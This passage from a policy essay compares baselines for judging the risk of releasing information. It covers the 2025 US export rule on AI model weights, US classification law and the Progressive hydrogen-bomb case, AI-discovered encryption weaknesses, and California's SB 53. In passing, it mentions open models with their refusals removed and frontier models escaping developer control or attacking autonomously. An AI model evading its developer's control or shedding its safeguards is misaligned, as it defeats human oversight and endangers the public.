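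The Dutch academy wanted the state to act earlier still, and proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards, while they could still change or drop an experiment. The commission would have remained available throughout a project, because researchers don't know what they will find and the initial judgement could be wrong. Fouchier's team, for example, was surprised by its own result. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices already had the necessary expertise. The academy regretted this, partly because both offices belong to the government and so are not independent.

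## The 2025 US rule on model weights: a threshold set by the best open model

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule under which publishing one AI model could end export control on that model and on other companies' secret models. By contrast, publishing a flu paper or a piece of encryption code can end control only on the paper or code itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. But the rule expressed a floating baseline as a number, so we can work out what a new open model would have changed.

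### Which weights needed a licence

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a simple network, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of pieces of training data. Training a trillion parameters on 17 trillion pieces of text therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model at or above the threshold to any country. BIS would normally refuse, but companies based in 18 friendly places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also covered foreign developers that trained their models on chips subject to American export law. Customers abroad could still use a closed model over the internet.

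Published weights needed no licence, however large the model, because the published-information exemption covered them. For closed models, the licence threshold was 10²⁶ operations or the number needed to match the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. Officials would identify that model from an aggregate of common benchmarks, then estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods.

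BIS also wanted companies to be able to adapt open models for their own uses. A closed model built on a published one therefore needed a licence only if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of F, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵. The regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is a quarter of 10²⁶.)

### One release, three times the floor

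Suppose that matching the best open model takes 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the floor is still 10²⁶. Someone then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using the most efficient published methods. The floor triples to 3 × 10²⁶, and the limit on added training rises from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵. The effect on various closed models would be as follows:

| Closed model | Before the release | After the release |
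|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Licence needed | No licence |
| Trained from scratch with 4 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The old open model, plus 5 × 10²⁵ of added training | Licence needed | No licence |
| The new open model, plus 5 × 10²⁵ | Did not exist | No licence |
| The new open model, plus 10 × 10²⁵ | Did not exist | Licence needed |

A developer couldn't raise the floor by wasting computing power. If the best published methods could match the new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the floor would rise only to 2 × 10²⁶, even if the developer had used more. But a developer with an efficient secret method could raise the floor above the number of operations it had used. If it published a model trained with 10²⁶ operations that everyone else would need 3 × 10²⁶ to match, the floor would rise to 3 × 10²⁶.

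The rule did not limit how far one release could raise the threshold. A model that doubles the risk would fail a 10% rule, but under 4E091 its developer could publish it without a licence, and publication would also remove the licence requirement for many weaker models.

### Who could move the floor

Anyone in any country could raise the threshold by publishing a strong enough model, without telling BIS. The agency expected increasingly powerful models to come from foreign sources, and by late 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the best open ones. BIS would have refused to let a Chinese developer have the weights of a leading American model, but that developer could have lifted the export control on the model by publishing a better one.

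In practice, officials would have had some control over the timing. Few developers disclose how many operations they use, and F is an estimate of what other people would need. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or on a published technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model. Until officials gave a figure, a cautious company would probably have kept applying for licences.

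The exemption also gave companies a reason to publish their weights, because a company that could not get a licence to send them to one foreign customer could avoid the requirement by releasing them to everyone. The developer of an encryption program can do the same by publishing its source code.

For chips, the same rule used a limit that rose on a schedule and that other developers could not influence. BIS capped how much computing power an approved foreign data-centre company could install in each country. The cap grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, and BIS chose the figures to stay about twelve months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. Each year, officials from four departments would review the limits for later years. Such a schedule can be badly wrong if the forecast is, but a new open model cannot immediately loosen it. BIS could have treated weights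 similarly, by reviewing each major open release and deciding whether to raise the threshold.

### Weights already abroad

Suppose a Norwegian company keeps a closed American model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, in a secure data centre in Brazil. Once someone publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, 4E091 no longer covers the Norwegian company's model, and the American developer can export more copies without a licence under that entry. Can the Norwegian company also stop guarding the copy it has?

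The conditions on the Norwegian company would probably lapse, judging by an answer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *SNAP-R FAQs* about a programme for approved foreign buyers. If a change to the control list means that an item no longer needs a licence, the programme's conditions also stop applying to items the buyer already has, on the day BIS publishes the change. With 4E091, however, F would rise without any change to the list, so there would be no publication date on which the conditions would lapse. The company would do well to ask BIS first.

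If it did relax its security and someone copied the weights, a later and stricter rule could not retrieve them.

### Why BIS let the floor rise

BIS controlled weights because they are the part of a model that a hostile government or terrorist group would find hardest to replace. Either could reproduce the design and code more easily, but would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own weights.

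BIS let the threshold rise because attackers have, in its words, "no incentive to divert" a model weaker than an open one. The EU Code exempts such models for the same reason. Similarly, BIS said it started at 10²⁶ because weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Requiring licenses for those weights would have burdened exporters and occupied officials while protecting very little.

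A floor fixed at 10²⁶ would have avoided drift, but companies would have needed licences for more and more obsolete weights.

BIS said less about the open models that would raise the floor. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that "for now" the benefits of publishing such models outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could study their safety, and small companies had built many of the best translation programs on them. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, but did not name a level of risk at which it would reconsider.

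The agency cited a July 2024 report by NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department. NTIA also compared closed models with open ones, but it used the abilities of closed models as a good indication of what open ones might do later. It recommended that the government encourage audits of closed models that exceed the best open ones, or require such audits where it has the authority. Officials could then prepare before open models caught up, whereas 4E091 only recorded when they had caught up.

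### Counting operations

The argument for a rising floor depends on the number of training operations being a good measure of what a model can do. BIS called it "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research which found that models of a given design tend to perform better when trained with more computing power. It promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Counting operations is also practical because developers set a computing budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether they will need a licence. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can train towards the tests.

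Because designs improve, developers can build a more capable model below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations every year, so the threshold isn't an anchored baseline. Kimi K2.5 far outscored the older GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took about two thirds of 10²⁶ operations. If so, its weights would have needed no licence when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

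A provision meant to give exporters certainty would have made this worse. F could rise when someone published a better model, but it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose F is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and published methods become three times as efficient over the next year. Matching the same open model now takes only 10²⁶ operations, but F stays the same. A developer can use the new methods and 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations to build a closed model that would have taken 8.7 × 10²⁶ a year earlier, and export it without a licence. The baseline therefore drifts even if nobody publishes another model. Without the provision, though, a model that a company had exported freely could later have come under control.

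BIS also acknowledged that leading closed developers have secret methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. A closed model trained with slightly fewer operations than F could therefore be much better than the best open model and still need no licence, even though thieves would have a strong incentive to steal it. Conversely, a developer who used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model would have needed a licence for it even if Kimi K2.5, trained with a small fraction of that, did better on every test.

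General performance is only loosely related to danger. One of BIS's own examples was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts produce weapons. Such a model might need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Hacking ability can also rise sharply late in training, as it did when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 without training a new base model. A company that did the same to an open model and kept the result secret could have exported it freely, provided the added training stayed within the limit.

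BIS anticipated that developers might get around the count by distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished answers from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on answers from its own closed model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model counts as having used at least 2.1 × 10²⁶ and needs a licence unless F is higher. If the answers come from an open model instead, the company adds only the operations spent on generating them.

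Comparing models' capabilities directly, separately for each danger, would have avoided most of these errors. But developers could not have known before training whether their weights would need a licence. The EU Code's exemption is based on comparing capabilities, though the Code doesn't specify which ones.

### Repeal in two steps

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and would replace it. The guidance it issued at the same time dealt with chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

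A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against 4E091, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

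The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed 4E091 from the control list. As of early December 2026, no other entry for model weights appeared to have replaced it. Unpublished weights presumably still fall under the general export rules on forbidden uses and buyers.

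The November rule instead limits the computing power that foreign developers can use to train models. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This makes it harder for those companies to produce new weights, including open ones, but does not affect weights they have already published.

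The government has also begun to look at models before release. On 3 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for testing advanced models, and in August they previewed a voluntary version to AI companies. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that this version exempted open-weight models but officials were considering whether to include them. The government has also restricted individual models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it limited to citizens in June 2026.

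A licence requirement for open weights would raise the constitutional question the courts left open in Bernstein's case. 4E091 largely avoided it by covering only weights that their owners had chosen not to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

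## Classified information after it leaks

In the United States, a leaked secret remains classified, even after a newspaper publishes it, until an official declassifies it. Under 4E091, by contrast, someone outside the government could have loosened American control of closed models by publishing a better model.

### Leaks and official releases

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for most government secrets. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or cryptology, and the official must be able to describe the damage disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

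Information qualifies for classification only if disclosing it could cause damage. Once a secret has been on a newspaper's front page, printing it again may do no further harm, so it arguably no longer qualifies. The order partly accepts this argument, because it requires officials to declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards. But an unauthorised disclosure of "identical or similar information" does not declassify anything automatically, so although a leak can give officials a reason to lower the baseline, it stays in place until they act.

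Classification is meant to be temporary. Officials normally set an end date within ten years, or up to 25 years for more sensitive material. They set longer periods for information such as the identities of informants.

When the government itself has declassified and released information, the head of the agency can reclassify it only by approving each document's reclassification in writing, to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". The agency must also be able to recover the information reasonably and without drawing undue attention to it. President Reagan's order on classification, *Executive Order 12356* (1982), already required that recovery be reasonably possible. President Clinton banned such reclassification in 1995, and President George W. Bush restored it in 2003.

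An agency can reclassify information it has released only if it can recover it. If it sent one paper copy to a historian, it can ask for the copy back, although the historian will then learn which page matters. If thousands of people have downloaded a file, the release is a one-way ratchet, because the agency can't recover every copy. Leaked information, by contrast, stays classified whether or not anyone can recover it. Otherwise a leaker could end the classification by spreading enough copies.

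Agencies have tried to make documents secret again after copies were already public. Between 1995 and 2006, they removed more than 25,000 documents from the open shelves of the National Archives. The historian Matthew Aid noticed because he had copied some of them years earlier. The State Department had already published others in its histories. Government auditors found that about a quarter of the withdrawals they sampled were clearly unjustified.

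### Secret from the start

Information about nuclear weapons is covered by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The restriction has no end date. It applies from the moment the information exists, without an official having to mark it, which is why lawyers call the information "born secret".

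The definition of Restricted Data also doesn't require the government to own or control the information. As the government reads the law, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has created Restricted Data and may not publish it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that restriction is constitutional.

The rules differ like this:

| What happens | Legal status afterwards |
|---|---|
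| Someone leaks a classified document | Still classified, however many copies exist |
| The government declassifies and releases a document | Public, unless the agency can quietly recover it and meets the other conditions |
| A private person independently works out an ordinary government secret | The person's own work is not classified |
| A private person independently works out a nuclear weapon design | Restricted Data, as the government reads the law |

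### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The government tested its reading in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no security clearance, had spent months working out the principle of the hydrogen bomb. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He read encyclopaedias and unclassified reports, interviewed scientists, and toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission.

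When the department saw a draft, it told the magazine that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction.

The magazine argued that Morland had used only public material, which any diligent person could find. Its experts pointed to an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The government replied that some of Morland's concepts had never been public. It also claimed that public facts could become secret again if someone combined them in a way that endangered national security.

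The second claim has some merit. Suppose that a bomb designer has to make four choices, each with two options, and that public sources support both options for every choice. That leaves 16 possible designs. An article that uses only those sources but picks the right option each time narrows the 16 to one, and that selection was not public before. But anyone with the same sources and enough patience can make the same selection, so this kind of secret lasts only until someone else does the work. Under this claim, a writer also cannot know in advance which combinations of lawful facts are unlawful.

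Obama's order contains a milder version, which lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a relationship that the separate items don't. But that power covers only information the government owns or controls, whereas in 1979 the government claimed power over a journalist's own notes.

Warren did not need the claim about compilation, because he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war that would end everyone's freedoms.

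The Atomic Energy Act restricts the data regardless of what has already been published, but when Warren decided on the injunction, he also asked how much time the article would save compared with the sources already available. His test was marginal, so its result depended on a baseline of available sources, and that baseline soon changed.

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government, which had declassified the report by mistake, removed it, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The next day the government announced that it would drop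 the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

The injunction had delayed the article by about six months. Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether assembling public facts can create a new secret.

### What silence protects

Hansen's letter did not declassify anything. Later in 1979 the Energy Department declassified one statement, that radiation from a fission explosive in a hydrogen bomb can compress and ignite a separate component containing fusion fuel. Any elaboration stayed classified. Officials had lowered the baseline, but they declassified much less than Hansen and Morland had published.

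The remaining restrictions mostly apply to people with security clearances. An engineer at a weapons laboratory could lose a job or go to prison for explaining something that a magazine had already printed. This makes some sense, since the engineer could correct the magazine's mistakes.

The Energy Department also forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on what appears in public. Suppose eight bomb designs are circulating and only one works. A foreign laboratory would have to test up to eight, but if an official confirms the right one, the laboratory can skip the rest. Officials can't safely deny the false designs either, because their silence about the last one would give it away. They have to refuse to comment on all of them, including obvious nonsense.

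In *The Progressive*'s case, the government broke this rule by going to court. To get the injunction, it had to argue that Morland's article contained real secrets, which confirmed to readers that he was broadly right. When four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court filings had revealed sensitive information, the Energy Department classified their letter.

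Refusing to confirm can also protect relations with other countries. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had found years earlier that the prison existed, and newspapers had reported on it widely. But the United States had never officially confirmed its location, and the Supreme Court let the government continue to withhold confirmation, reasoning that foreign intelligence services need to trust the CIA to keep its promises of secrecy.

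None of these measures recovers copies that have leaked. Keeping the baseline fixed let the government preserve its authority over its own people and withhold useful confirmation of the leaked information, but after September 1979 a foreign weapons designer could read Morland's ideas as easily as they could already read Teller's encyclopaedia article.

### The price of the anchor

Treating public information as secret can look absurd from inside the government. After WikiLeaks began to publish American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office reminded federal employees that they still had to treat the cables as classified. The Library of Congress blocked the WikiLeaks site on its computers. Foreign diplomats could therefore read cables that American officials needed permission to read. The rule prevented people from declassifying a document by leaking it, but the government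 could have kept that protection and still let its employees read what had been published.

Overclassification makes the problem worse. Officials may face blame for failing to classify something dangerous, but rarely for classifying something harmless. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, about a leaked history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart warned that people stop taking the label seriously when everything is classified. If leaks reset the baseline automatically, they would at least clear away some needless secrets. Obama's order instead forbids classification to hide embarrassment or lawbreaking, tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt, and lets people with access challenge a classification. These remedies depend heavily on the agencies that made the original decisions.

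Secrecy can also obstruct research. The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". That wording protects a physicist studying stars but may not protect a mathematician studying encryption. The Atomic Energy Act restricts researchers more, because they can create Restricted Data without ever having seen a government document. In *The Progressive*'s case, the editors declined security clearances, so they could not read parts of the argument about their own article.

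### Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The findings did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, nonetheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

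Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, had decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

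The dispute is over whether the government should also slow the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The NSA pushed back on 8 December (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

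It is unclear which law would support such restrictions. Cryptology is one of the eight categories in Obama's order, but the order applies only if the government owns or controls the findings or had them produced. Cryptography has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a company's private discovery is not automatically classified. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended its proposals as formal requirements. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work if it were classified.

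Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees what. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, partly agrees. She welcomes careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond but opposes slowing discovery itself, arguing that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that stopping researchers from finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed.

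Goldwasser's argument is stronger for mathematics than for most secrets. A foreign government can rediscover a flaw in an equation by reasoning, much as Hansen worked out the ideas in Morland's article, but it can't deduce an informant's name that way. The December announcement may make rediscovery easier, because researchers now know there is something to find.

Theft is the best reason for a pause, since spies can't steal a discovery that a laboratory hasn't made. But a pause also uses up any lead the laboratory has. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories carried on at full speed, that pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. This estimate is rough, because a model's general ability is a poor predictor of when someone will find a particular flaw.

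Keeping the methods secret while research continues seems the better choice, because it gives companies time to replace weak encryption. There was no comparable way to make the hydrogen bomb harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones sooner. If the rival laboratories really are 90 days behind, they may find the same weaknesses before that work is done. New encryption also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and stored to decrypt later.

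## California's SB 53: a baseline that leaves out other AI models

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, is more lenient about public information than American classification law, under which information stays classified however many people have read it. A developer can disregard the danger from information that people can already find in books or on websites, but not from information they could otherwise get only from another general-purpose AI model. Because this baseline excludes information available only from other AI models, another company's new chatbot does not raise it.

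SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

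The law excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in a "substantially similar form", from something that is not a foundation model. A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

SB 53 sets no size threshold for foundation models, but it counts them as frontier models only if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a seventeenth of that, so its developer has no duties under SB 53 for that model. Because it is still a foundation model, other developers can't cite its answers as already public.

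Lawmakers added the exclusion late, as one of several changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Without it, a developer would have had to count even the danger from a model repeating a textbook. The exclusion therefore weakened the law, but the wording about foundation models limits how much weaker the law can become as AI spreads.

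### A textbook and an open model

Suppose a frontier model can explain a difficult step in making a biological weapon, and a textbook in many university libraries explains it in the same detail. The developer can then leave the model's explanation out when it assesses catastrophic risk.

Now suppose that no book, paper or website contains the explanation, but anyone can get it from an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The exclusion doesn't apply, so the developer has to count the explanation as a possible source of catastrophic risk, even if ten more open models give the same answer. Under a floating baseline, the frontier model would add little in either case.

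Many real cases lie between these two. A model might combine facts from twenty papers into one procedure, or work out why a particular user's experiment failed. The papers are public, but the model's output is arguably not available in a "substantially similar form", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't define. The US government argued in 1979 that Howard Morland's article could reveal a secret by assembling public facts. That argument is easier to accept here because the result is a risk assessment, not a ban on publishing. Much of what a novice gains from a chatbot is probably help with selecting information and troubleshooting, so a broad reading of "similar form" could let a developer exclude most of the danger without citing any AI model.

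A developer might also argue that its model does not "materially contribute" if an open model already gives the same help. But that argument would leave little point in ruling out foundation models as sources. The stricter reading, which leaves other models out of the baseline, therefore seems better, though the text does not settle the question.

### How the wording changed

The exclusion comes from SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the choice of baseline could have decided whether a model was released.

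The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill's March 2024 version, which applied to harms "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one of similar performance. The bill therefore compared each model with a world that had no covered models, so a developer could cite weaker models as alternatives but not a rival's covered model.

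By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had added to the baseline those covered models that qualified for an exemption because they were not dangerous. A model could qualify if its general capability was no greater than that of another exempt model. This allowed a chain of comparisons, as the lenient reading of the EU Code does, but without any allowance for small gains, so general capability could not rise along the chain. Skill in biology still could, because a model might match an exempt model in general capability but be better at biology, and this more dangerous model would then have joined the baseline. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that removed the exemption.

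The bill that passed in August excluded harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" if the sources were not covered models or their derivatives. According to the California Legislature's final text, a newly trained model was by then covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A cheaper model was a valid source, so a developer could have cited Kimi K2.5. As developers learned to build stronger models for less money, more dangerous answers would have entered the baseline. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but not the $100 million threshold.

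SB 53 closed this gap by replacing "covered model" with "foundation model", but it also dropped the reference to an "ordinary person". A comment under the forum post *My takes on SB 1047* points out that the earlier bill could hold a developer responsible for public information if an ordinary person could not have accessed it. Under SB 53, a developer has a better case for excluding public information that only a specialist would know how to find.

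Specialised AI tools are another weak point, because the release of a narrow enough model can still raise this baseline. A model that is trained on and produces only protein sequences is probably not a foundation model under SB 53. If someone published such a model and it could design a new toxin, a frontier developer could cite the design as already public.

### New York and Illinois

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) held a developer responsible for another person's attack only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely", but it stated no baseline for that comparison. The version that passed in June instead required the developer's activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm to be foreseeable and preventable. A developer could have compared its model with a library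 or with the newest open model, and a court would have had to choose the baseline. The choice would have mattered because the June text also barred releases that created an unreasonable risk.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor compromised on a version that borrowed much of California's text. The New York State Senate's amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, repeats SB 53's exclusion word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

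| Text | Operative words | Can a developer cite another AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "without access to a covered model" | Yes, if it is below the bill's threshold |
| SB 1047, as passed | "sources other than a covered model" | Yes, if it is small or cheap enough |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | "substantially easier or more likely" | Left open |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "substantial factor" | Left open |
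| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | "a source other than a foundation model" | Not a general-purpose one |

New York also kept a clause that lets a large developer argue, after a disaster, that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. A developer could use it to blame an open model that the attacker had also used. That argument would concern who caused a particular harm, and would not excuse the developer from assessing the risk beforehand.

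### When a model's answer becomes a web page

Suppose someone asks the open-weight model the question from the second example and posts its answer on a public website. Under a literal reading of the exclusion, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so every developer can now exclude the explanation. The model that wrote the answer could still be considered its true source, but the exclusion depends on where people can get the information, and a developer often couldn't tell who or what wrote a page.

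If a search engine uses a foundation model to write a summary above its results, the summary should not count as a separate source, but a page it links to does, and AI may have written that page. Textbooks and review articles also count, and their authors may have used a chatbot. The baseline can therefore rise without anyone trying to evade the law.

This drift should be slower than under a floating baseline. Suppose an open model can give 1,000 hazardous explanations that appear in no book, and people post 50 of them in the first year. A floating baseline would include all 1,000 on the day of release. SB 53's baseline would include only the 50 that were posted, and those would be hard to remove, but developers would still have to count the other 950.

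A cut-off date would exclude later pages, regardless of who or what wrote them. California has not scheduled an official review of this point. Every year, starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers are at the frontier. The legislature would have to take up the definition of catastrophic risk on its own initiative.

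### Hacking is not information

The exclusion applies only to information that a model outputs. It doesn't cover a network break-in by an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, even if the agent uses only techniques found in textbooks. It also doesn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

SB 53 comes close to setting an absolute criterion for these dangers. Even though the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, Anthropic can't use the exclusion to omit the risk that Mythos 5 will attack someone on its own. It could only try the weaker argument about "materially contribute".

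A larger gap is that the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a model to plan and write an attack but directs each step, the harm falls outside the definition, whatever the baseline. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure.

A model can help with weapons by acting as well as by explaining. An agent might order materials or operate laboratory equipment for someone who could not manage alone. A developer could exclude instructions that also appear in a textbook from its assessment, but it would still have to assess the rest of the model's help, because a textbook can't carry out the instructions.

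### What a developer has to do

The definition sets the subject of SB 53's other provisions, which are mainly duties to publish and report, but imposes no duties itself. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

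SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. In the second example, the developer would have to assess the explanation that only an open model gives, but could then release its own model with whatever safeguards its framework allowed. The framework can even contain a floating baseline. OpenAI would still be following its published framework, as SB 53 requires, if it lowered its safeguards under section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework and met the conditions there.

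This makes the strict baseline easy to comply with. Its main drawback is that companies have to analyse and describe some dangers they could not reduce by withholding a model. If the same baseline decided whether a company could release a model, as it might have under SB 1047, the public could lose a useful model for little gain in safety.

SB 53's definition matters more for what companies may claim. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company found that its model gives expert-level help with a weapon, but announced that the model poses no catastrophic risk because open models give the same help, the state could argue that the announcement is misleading, since that reason is not valid under the law. The company could safely claim that its model adds little to what open models offer, if that is true. The rule also exempts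 reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect a defensible reading of "materially contribute".

Outsiders may struggle to find out what a company excluded, because it publishes only summaries of its assessments. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will have access to unredacted documents, so they could check whether a company treated something as public merely because another chatbot would reveal it.

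## Measuring against a fixed date: the pre-AI baseline

SB 53 keeps other AI models out of a legal definition of risk. A developer can do something similar in its own tests by comparing each new model with the tools people had at a fixed date. Michael Chen and Jide Alaga describe this choice in their 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

### Two meanings of "small marginal risk"

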